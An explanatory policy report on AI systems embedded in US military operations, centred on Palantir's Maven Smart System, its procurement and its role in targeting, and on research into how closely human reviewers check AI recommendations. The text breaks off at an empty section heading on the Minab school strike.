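# AI Systems Embedded in Defence: Operational Influence, Procurement and Oversight

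## What embedded defence AI is and how armed forces buy it

Embedded defence AI is artificial intelligence software that an armed force has built into its data, routines and orders, so that personnel do everyday work through it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to search drone video, find possible targets, plan supply and draft documents. Private companies build much of this software and keep changing it after delivery. Most of the public evidence comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War). Its flagship system is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform from the US software company Palantir that combines intelligence feeds, AI models and strike planning on one map. MSS had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K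 personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

When that many people work through one product, the product and the people who control it can change what an armed force does, even without legal power over the force. Much of this influence begins in procurement, the process of choosing, contracting for and paying for software. Governments can also use procurement to limit that influence.

### Embedded systems and stand-alone tools

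An officer who pastes a report into a chatbot, reads the summary and writes her own assessment elsewhere is using a stand-alone tool. If the chatbot fails, she loses some time. The same model becomes part of an embedded system when it summarises every report as it arrives and pins the summary to a map that the next person in the chain opens to start work. Removing it would then mean finding another route for the data and retraining everyone who relied on the map.

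Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), made much the same point to Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). He wrote that "the world's best computer vision models mean nothing inside a broken workflow", and described analysts swivelling between eight disconnected screens. The team behind MSS therefore sent engineers to sit with military users, study how they worked and build the tools around that.

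An AI system is more deeply embedded when it has replaced the alternatives, when units are ordered to use it, and when personnel are trained on it, since people tend to keep using what they learned first. MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Stanley in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The news site DefenseScoop reported that the Marine Corps has ordered its units to file situation reports through a new app inside MSS. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes a standard eight-hour operator course and efforts to bring MSS into officer education.

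### The layers of a system

The bottom layer is the data feeds, which carry drone and satellite video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the reported positions of friendly units. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed data from 179 sources into its version of the Maven Smart System (MSS). The figure comes from Katrina Manson's book on the programme, as cited in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

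The platform sits above the feeds. Many sensors produce data in formats that other systems cannot read, so the platform translates the data, matches records about the same place or object, and keeps one live picture for all users. Palantir provides the platform in MSS.

AI models then analyse the joined data. Computer-vision models detect objects in images and draw boxes around them. Large language models (LLMs), general-purpose models trained on text, answer questions and look for patterns across thousands of those detections. Organisations other than the platform's builder can supply these models. A US intelligence agency has produced vision models for MSS, and the AI company Anthropic supplied its LLM, Claude.

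Applications and AI agents put model outputs to practical use. An application might contain a list of targets or a reporting form. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. MSS includes a studio where users can set up their own assistants. The last layer is the users, who range from analysts at remote posts to the Joint Staff in Washington.

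Each layer may belong to a different organisation, which makes errors hard to trace. A wrong box on the map could come from an old photograph, a weak model or a mistake in matching two records, and the person looking at the screen may have no way to tell which. A force can, at least in principle, add a sensor or change a model and leave the rest in place. The platform is different because everything else connects through it.

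### Formal authority and operational influence

Formal authority is the legal power to decide. A commander has it over a strike, and Congress has it over the budget. Operational influence is the effect that a system or its supplier has on what a force does. Either can have this influence without formal authority and without anyone breaking a rule. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) points out that growing reliance on automated analysis can shape how humans decide, even though the Pentagon maintains that they remain in the loop.

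The software influences decisions most plainly through its outputs. When an MSS user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it. The user may choose any of them, but the ranking determines which she sees first, and she may never consider an option the software leaves out. This influence can be helpful if the ranking includes something a tired analyst would have missed. It is hard to measure because nobody records what the commander would have chosen without the list.

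The supplier has a different kind of influence, through its terms of sale and the updates it makes. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute over a company's conditions for AI used inside a military platform.

Officials who control the system gain influence over their own colleagues. The Marine Corps order on situation reports is a small example, because whoever designs the form decides which facts every unit must send to headquarters and which ones headquarters will see only if someone thinks to ask.

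The state that owns the system also has influence over its allies. MSS has a tool that tracks US rules on sharing intelligence with foreigners, processes requests and sends out whatever the rules allow, so what a partner knows about the battlefield depends partly on American disclosure policy. The United States, through its European command, also co-developed the online environment where it, NATO and the European Union coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine. Stanley presents this as successful cooperation and mentions no case in which Washington withheld access, but a state that runs a shared system could do so.

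### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

MSS grew out of Project Maven, whose history explains why so many parties are involved in the system. Maven's first director, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had helped bring Palantir's data software to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011. By combining records from different sources, the software showed that American troops had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare.

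On 26 April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, signed a memo that set up an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team". Breaking Defense (2017) reported that its job was to develop AI to sort the drone video that was overwhelming human analysts. The team started with six people, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that its tools reached the fight against the Islamic State quickly, whereas most defence programmes take years or decades. The aims were modest by present standards. In the Department of War's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor spoke of detecting 38 classes of objects and letting one analyst do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

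Google was an early partner. According to C4ISRNet (2018), details of its role spread among its employees and then became public. The company withdrew in 2018 after staff protests. Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since.

In 2022 the Pentagon split Project Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, took the vision models and other work on maps and pictures, while the CDAO paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that deal with text. An official blamed Congress for delaying the handover (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract to expand MSS from a prototype with a limited number of operators to a system with thousands of users in five commands. Palantir also agreed to integrate other firms'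 AI (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

On 9 March 2026, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that oversight of MSS pass from the NGA to the CDAO. He tied the transfer to CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all services and with allies. In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, under a presidential order that replaces "artificial intelligence" in official language. The official announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), says existing programmes will continue without interruption. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that later that month spokespersons would not say who was directing the MSS programme. This leaves a gap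 in accountability, because whoever directs the programme has some control over a system used across the force, and outsiders cannot hold an unnamed official to account.

### The steps of a purchase

American procurement law mostly predates AI. A purchase normally starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the force needs. The command or agency that will use the software normally decides this with the office that will manage the purchase. With AI, the vendor's offer sometimes comes first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 purchases at four agencies by Congress's audit office, found vendors introducing AI that nobody had specified. One civilian agency bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. Such purchases are fast, but the contract may contain no terms on AI, which raises the risk of unplanned costs and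 unreliable performance later.

The next step is choosing a supplier. A contracting officer, the official with legal power to commit the government, either invites and compares offers or makes a sole-source award to one company without competition, which normally needs a written justification. Senior officials can strongly influence this choice before it reaches a contracting officer. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that an August 2026 memo told Pentagon agencies to find uses for Palantir's software, with up to $244 million in sole-source work, and did not mention the required justifications. The memo reversed the usual order, in which agencies identify a need and then look for a product.

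The Pentagon often begins buying new technology with a prototype agreement. Congress lets it use "other transaction" agreements, which sit largely outside the standard procurement regulation and can cover research, prototypes and follow-on production. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements of this type with four leading AI companies. Stanley told Congress that his office had cut the time to make such awards from years to as little as 45 days. This faster route leaves out standard protections, such as clauses for checking a contractor's costs, unless the officials who draft the agreement think of them and negotiate them in.

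A contract or agreement usually has a ceiling, the most the government may order under it. Each of the four agreements from July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is easily mistaken for spending, especially in headlines. Under an "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contract, the type the Pentagon used for MSS in 2024, officials place separate orders as needs arise and may never reach the ceiling. They can also raise it, as they did for MSS, from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion within a year.

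The software needs security accreditation before it may run on a military network. An authorising official reviews the risks and grants or refuses an authorisation to operate. For MSS, Feinberg moved this power from the NGA to the undersecretary for research and engineering. Accreditation also narrows the market, since a company without access to classified networks cannot compete for work on them. CSIS notes that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and its LLM was the one MSS used.

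Software that lasts may become a program of record, an approved programme with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Pentagon leaders grant the status, and Congress approves the funding each year. In his memo, Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September 2026 for the Maven Smart System (MSS) to become a program of record and argued that the status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Writing almost two months after the deadline, Vincent mentions the directive but does not report that the status had taken effect.

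Observers disagree somewhat about what the label changes. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it made MSS as permanent as any Pentagon programme can be. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University saw it mainly as a signal to the armed services to take up training and maintenance. She doubted that MSS would have grown as it did if it had held that status from the start, because she attributed its success to having "very little structure". The two views are compatible. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that MSS was already in use at every US combatant command by then, so the formal decision to keep it came after the force was already using it daily.

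The last step is renewal, which recurs each time a contract nears its end. The programme office and the contracting officer decide whether to extend the contract, open it to competition or let it end. Feinberg directed that all MSS contracts move to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, a single contract that sets terms and prices for a whole organisation's purchases. That puts the Army in charge of future contracting, while the CDAO runs the programme.

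### Rules written for hardware

In a traditional weapons purchase, the big decisions come early. Engineers settle on a design, testers try it, the government accepts it, and a factory makes copies that stay much the same for years. The official who signs the acceptance knows roughly what the force will have in five years.

Nobody can be sure that an AI system will keep performing as it did when a force first acquired it. The supplier issues updates, engineers retrain models, and users connect new data. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable as conditions diverge from its training data, a problem called model drift. Often the force does not own a copy of the system. Stanley has described MSS as software-as-a-service, which means the military pays for access to a product that Palantir maintains. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said in 2017, adding that an algorithm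 needs work throughout its life.

The Pentagon has created a separate software pathway, a set of procurement rules under which teams release small versions, collect users' feedback and revise. GAO reviewed the armed services' policies and found that those for the software pathway fully incorporated this cycle, but those for urgent needs, major weapons and the "middle tier" (a route for prototyping or fielding a system within about five years) did not. AI bought as a component of an aircraft or missile could therefore still fall under rules that treat it as a finished part.

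Stanley said that programs of record are "built for scale" but not for speed, and that in the past they too often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival. The same testimony supported making MSS a program of record. These positions are largely compatible, since a stable budget and fast updates can coexist if officials keep checking the product after they buy it, which is a different job from approving a design once. Each update to a ranking algorithm or a vision model can change what commanders see, and it may reach them without a new requirement, competition or signature.

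## From sensor data to strike options: AI in intelligence and targeting

A strike through MSS can involve six steps: sensor data arrive, a vision model marks an object, an analyst checks the mark, the software ranks the available weapons, a person orders the strike, and sensors report the result. People hold formal authority throughout, but the software makes smaller selections before and between their decisions, and each selection limits the next person's options.

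### One detection, step by step

Suppose a drone films a truck on a desert road that may be carrying a missile launcher. The video joins the other live feeds in MSS. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East, had 179 such feeds, according to Rear Admiral Liam Hulin in Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024). Before the video arrives, people have decided where to send the drone and which feeds to connect. MSS won't show a launcher on a road that no sensor covers, so an empty area on the map may only mean that nobody looked there.

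Even so, far less footage goes unexamined than before. Robert Work, who launched Project Maven, recalled at the same conference as Hulin that seven-person teams working every day of the week could process about 15 percent of the video from Predator drones. Software can run on all of it, but the truck still escapes notice if the model fails to recognise it.

MSS can also restrict data and change its interface to suit a user's role and security clearance, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system. Two people can therefore open the same map and see different evidence about the same truck.

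The vision model draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it. Models of this kind normally give each detection a score, and the software shows only detections above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but hides more real launchers. Users can also choose which models to run. Probasco heard from soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made a model less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. Other operators switched models off when accuracy dropped. These cases are encouraging, but they depend on someone noticing the problem. Missed launchers are harder to notice than false detections because there is no box on the screen to check.

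Speed matters here too, since the truck may drive away. In 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, warned that the number of models and detections had grown while computing power had stayed at its 2017 level. The system was already starting to slow down.

Next, an analyst checks whether the truck carries a launcher. CSIS describes this validation as quick and straightforward. But the NGA gets millions of detections a day, and Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the agency was using AI to help sift through them. So one program affects which of another program's detections a person ever examines. A confirmed label also establishes only what the object is, and does not show who is in the house next to it. In the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, staff still had to locate possible targets, filter out those they could not lawfully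 strike, set priorities and assign each target to a unit. The value of the analyst's check also depends on how readily people disagree with a machine, which researchers have studied directly.

MSS then helps match a weapon to the target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user compares nearby aircraft and other assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. Their order depends on the weight given to each factor. If time counts most, a jet six minutes away comes first, even if a slower drone has a smaller warhead that would do less damage to the house. CSIS notes that MSS shows information about civilian populations in the same interface, but CSIS does not mention danger to civilians among the factors that users compare. The operational software may well include factors that the demonstrations left out. Either way, a list of weapons contains only ways to hit the truck, so the user has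 to think of other options, such as watching it for another hour.

Once the chain of command approves, the user can send the order from the same screen. Before MSS, staff worked across several systems, and Hulin described them retyping data from one screen into another, risking an error with every digit. MSS removes those errors and saves time. It also removes steps where another person handled the information and might have questioned it. It is hard to say how often such questions stopped a mistaken strike.

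Finally, sensors scan the road again and staff record the damage in MSS. Video from above can show a burnt-out truck, but it is less reliable for determining who was inside or whether the launcher was a decoy. If the original label was wrong, the mistake may not be visible in the wreckage. The next planner learns from a report of a hit that the weapon worked, but learns much less about whether the target was the right one.

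The Army is automating more of this sequence in other equipment. TITAN, a ground station that combines data from space, air and ground sensors, nominates targets automatically to shorten the time from detection to firing. Smith (2026), in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*, reported that the Army had ordered its first eight production systems, with Palantir in charge of production and software. A nomination goes further than a box on a video because it proposes striking the object. Staff can reject it, but they may be less likely to look for a launcher that the station did not nominate.

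Targeting data also reach weapon crews sooner. The Department of War has described a 2025–26 exercise in which a rocket-artillery unit practised loading its launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying it while receiving targeting data through MSS. Soon after landing, the crew could be ready to fire at targets that other people and programs had selected while it travelled.

### What language models add

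The vision model recognises the truck and little else. An LLM can work with related information, such as old reports, earlier sightings and the rules on who may see the picture. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An analyst could ask in ordinary English which roads similar trucks had used that month, rather than doing a long search.

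When an LLM condenses 3,000 detections into a one-page summary, it leaves out nearly all of them, and the analyst has to trust that it dropped the right ones. LLMs also sometimes produce fluent statements that have no basis in the data. A false pattern in a summary is harder to catch than a single false detection, because the analyst has to check it against the detections they were trying to avoid reading.

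Palantir puts LLMs into MSS through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished company documents, describes several of its tools:

- Maven Threads lets users upload their own documents and run one-off analyses on them.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that have an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets people build, test and release LLM functions without writing code.

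With Logic, an intelligence officer could make a function that reads every incoming report and flags those about missile launchers. Colleagues who work from the flagged reports would depend on her criteria and be affected by any mistakes the model makes in applying them. Ordinary users, as well as engineers, can therefore shape what other people see. This probably makes the software more useful, since the officer knows her problem better than a developer does, but it also creates more filters that somebody needs to check.

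LLMs can also draft plans. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed courses of action and used the same interface to advance parts of the plan. The scenario was imaginary and showed capabilities the company had yet to build. By March 2026, Palantir was publishing examples in which agents took detections from another company's AI, or from drone sensors, and recommended next steps. An error by the detection model can then reach a commander in the agent's well-written recommendation. Staff who start from a draft may also spend their time amending it and never develop an option it left out.

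Machine-Assisted Disclosure, the MSS tool for sharing intelligence with allies, includes a library of disclosure policies that an LLM helps users search. If the model misreads a policy, the United States could reveal a secret or hold back a warning that a partner needed. More partners are adopting the platform themselves. Poland, for example, signed a contract for MSS in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

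The most specific public evidence on how much the US military uses these models comes from a June 2026 court statement by Stanley, in a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies the data centres of Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanley said MSS users process nearly two billion tokens (the small units of text that LLMs read and write) a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, or up to 6 million pages. He also said that Grok, xAI's LLM, had helped US forces deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. According to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), he did not explain how operators had used it. The Justice Department filed the statement to try to get the lawsuit dismissed, so Stanley had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

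His statement is also hard to reconcile with other accounts. CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered the LLM functions of MSS "to date", and cited reporting that the Pentagon used Claude through MSS in the same war. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon had been relying on a single AI vendor. Both models may have been running, perhaps for different tasks. But outsiders cannot judge how well a model performed in a strike if they cannot establish which company's model was used.

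### Measures of speed and volume

The largest claim about speed comes from an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, who said that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This claim is difficult to assess without knowing which tasks the official timed. Whitworth gave a narrower example from a recent exercise, in which one targeting cell cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes.

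A better-known figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS. Participants practise finding, choosing and hitting targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. Probasco wrote that about 20 people using MSS had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American campaign that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

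Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025, in very similar words, and said that the corps had exceeded the old cell's performance. CSIS quotes Probasco's sentence as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. All three are probably repeating a single claim, and none defines "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or hits. Probasco based her study on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the project, and on a visit to one development exercise. General Erik Kurilla, who championed the work at the corps, had judged the team by the efficiency of its targeting, so many of her interviewees had a stake in the result.

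The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, in which targets can hide among civilians and shoot back. And the 20 people were not the whole workforce, since at least 21 companies had helped develop the software and their engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises. But a hundredfold difference is large enough that, even after correcting for these problems, MSS very likely lets a much smaller staff handle a given number of targets. Outsiders cannot tell how much smaller.

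Army leaders hoped to go further and have units make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which might be enough to discard an obvious false alarm but is very little time to find out who lives in a building.

In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury (Defense One, 2026). CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. However, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning "against this particular target set" (U.S. Army, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). A force with a prepared list can strike many targets on the first day without finding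 any of them that day, so the total does not measure how many targets AI found in 24 hours. MSS may still have helped to compile the list, keep it current and assign weapons to the targets.

The pace then fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) put the total at about 6,000 targets, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) put it at more than 11,000. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. These totals imply an average of roughly 420 targets a day from day 2 to day 13, 310 a day from then to day 29 and 220 a day after that. The decline fits a plan to strike prepared targets first, but a shortage of remaining targets or munitions would produce the same pattern.

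Stanley told a conference that Maven had helped the military strike those 13,000 targets, Harper reported. "Helped" could cover anything from finding a launcher to displaying a map. The April fact sheet does not mention AI. It counts ships as "damaged or destroyed" but other targets only as "struck", so it does not show whether the strikes destroyed those targets, whether the military had identified them correctly or whether losing them weakened Iran. It gives no figure for civilian harm, such as the deaths at a school in Minab. In the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Epic Fury the "most-precise aerial operation in history". Strike totals cannot support that description because they do not show how many strikes hit the wrong thing.

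User numbers have surely grown, but the figures also need care because officials may not have been counting the same thing. In May 2025 Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven, the agency's vision-model programme, across more than 35 military tools. CSIS gives more than 20,000 for MSS in the same month. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, reported a rise from about 50,000 to more than 100,000 people "using Maven" during 2026. At CENTCOM in 2024, 13,000 people had MSS accounts, but only about 2,500 logged in at least a few times a week.

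The Marine Corps is another case where access and use differ. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used MSS in one month of summer 2026. In October a new licence opened the system to every command in the service, including the reserves. Such a licence can multiply the number of people with access very quickly, but they may not all rely on MSS. Even a few regular users can have a large effect, however, if their work feeds into a commander's map.

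Officials have published much less about accuracy. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of a year's progress was how long the models took to produce results, and reported an 80 percent improvement. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven's models have become more accurate, improving "to meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no figures. It would be more useful to know what share of real launchers a model misses, and what share of the objects it labels as launchers are ordinary trucks, in different weather and terrain. Even those rates would only measure how well a model identifies objects, and a force whose model labelled every truck correctly could still strike trucks that did not matter or that had families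 beside them.

### Intelligence work outside targeting

The NGA also distributes some intelligence that no person has touched. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth described a standard template that surrounds each such product and bears the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Software fills in a table on the template that shows whether a machine analysed the image or distributed the product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to have this information so they could assess the product and ask further questions.

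The label is a sensible precaution, since readers might otherwise assume that an analyst had looked at the image. As Whitworth described it, though, the label shows the machine's role but not the chance that the machine is wrong. He also said that a human may need to double-check a model's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. When software analyses an image and sends out the result by itself, that check falls to the reader, who may be a general with little time to do it. Even without leading to a strike order, a report that troops are gathering near a border could change what a president believes about a crisis.

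Much of the agency's other automation is more routine. Whitworth said that new tools had produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks, taking 20 minutes a map instead of roughly two months. Another system, which handles messages about hazards to shipping, cut processing and preparation time by about 65 percent. Staff now use it to categorise 1,100 automated messages a day, with 35 percent fewer data-entry errors. Unusually, these results include a measure of quality as well as speed. Data-entry errors are easier to measure than strike errors because anyone can compare an entry with the original message, whereas the evidence about a target may be under rubble in hostile territory.

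The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also wants AI to help its analysts search vast stores of data. Its cybersecurity chief said that tasks that take days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who now runs the NGA, said in May 2026 that the agency was finishing a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). The amount of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*. This growth creates pressure to automate, but models also need people to check their output and label the examples they learn from. In 2024, Whitworth warned that asking analysts to spend 15 percent of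 their day labelling would cause problems. Unless the agency hires far more analysts, they will personally examine a shrinking share of what it collects.

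## How closely people check the system's recommendations

MSS can recommend a target or a weapon, but a person has to accept the recommendation before anyone fires. The armed forces count on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Whether she does depends on her judgement and training, and on how her superiors have arranged the work.

### How a recommendation becomes a decision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship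 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The Patriot accidents show why defaults matter. Crews who did nothing were relying on the machine, even if they had never decided to trust it. A targeting screen can have the same effect if accepting the top-ranked option takes one click and choosing another takes a search and a written reason.

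Time pressure makes it more attractive to accept a recommendation without checking it closely. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review intelligence on a target is "exceedingly small", though he gave no figures.

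A reviewer also needs an independent source to check the recommendation against. The separate systems that MSS replaced were slow, but analysts could check one against another. On a single platform, the map, the target file and an LLM's summary may all draw on the same database entry. Suppose that entry is ten years old and labels a building as a barracks. All three would repeat the label, and a reviewer who compared them would have checked only one source.

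Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This could push a reviewer either way, depending on which choice counts as inaction. If she must approve a new strike that MSS recommends, inaction means no strike, so the effect favours caution. But if the target is already on an approved list, removing it is the action. An officer who removes a real missile launcher can be blamed personally for the mistake, while one who leaves a school on the list can blame the list and the software. Overruling the system therefore seems likely to carry more blame in that situation, especially in a force that counts targets struck, but the research did not study strike cells.

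Commanders can also decide in advance how much certainty they require. Early reports on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants, suggested operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think this was probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, reviewers who carefully followed the rules would still have approved some wrong targets, and training them to be more sceptical would not have solved the problem.

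### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to AI in a simple military task. In 2022, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

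The main measure was how often people changed their answers. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People therefore seem to become more deferential with a little familiarity with AI, then less so as they gain more. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. These differences are modest, and switching is not necessarily a mistake, because the AI's advice may be correct.

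In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. To look separately at right and wrong advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which anyone who compared the picture with the guide could find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was correct, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched in about 8 percent of rounds and the comparison group in about 18 percent.

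The cadets did not appear better than the public at accepting good advice. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that aversion was much more common than bias. This probably overstates aversion, because the analysis seems to count cadets who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to change it. It covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the total of about 524 easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions).

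Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but reviewers in a strike cell usually can't test the software themselves, so they depend on what the supplier and the programme office tell them.

The gap between cadets and the public is encouraging, but its cause is hard to determine. West Point teaches cadets to work with AI, but they also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, but it can't fully separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets who volunteered for a study in 2025 and members of the public in 2022.

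The 8 percent figure cannot be taken as the rate at which officers approve wrong targets, because the experiment differed from work in a strike cell. Real reviewers are probably more careful than the participants were, since they usually have more than ten seconds, can consult colleagues and lawyers, and know that people may die. But two other differences may make them less likely to catch errors. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an MSS analyst may see the software's yellow box before she has formed her own view. The experiment's advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better models could therefore make fewer mistakes while reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

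The cadets' test also left out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine never flagged it. In targeting, that could be a missed launcher or a school that nobody added to a database.

The aircraft results are weak evidence of how officers treat LLM summaries, which may contain a dozen claims and are much harder to check than a single label. Attitude surveys are also a limited guide. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military groups trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on how it should be used. People with such views may still accept a plausible summary at the end of a long shift.

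### Minutes per target

With a fixed number of reviewers, more targets mean less time to check each one. Suppose a force has 20 reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day, giving them 14,400 minutes in total (20 × 12 × 60). At 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, they have about 14 minutes per target. At 342 a day, the average over the first 38 days, they have about 42 minutes. If two people must check every target separately, the time for each check falls to about 7 and 21 minutes.

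This example is only illustrative, and the real number of reviewers may be much higher because many cells work in parallel. Analysts also prepare many targets before a war, so a site struck on the first day may have received hours of attention. But work done years earlier misses anything that has changed since. Prepared lists also run out. According to Axios's sources, cited by O'Connor, Cooper had told Pentagon leaders and the White House by July 2026 that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Staff have to check any new targets during the war, when they have less time.

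### The Minab school strike

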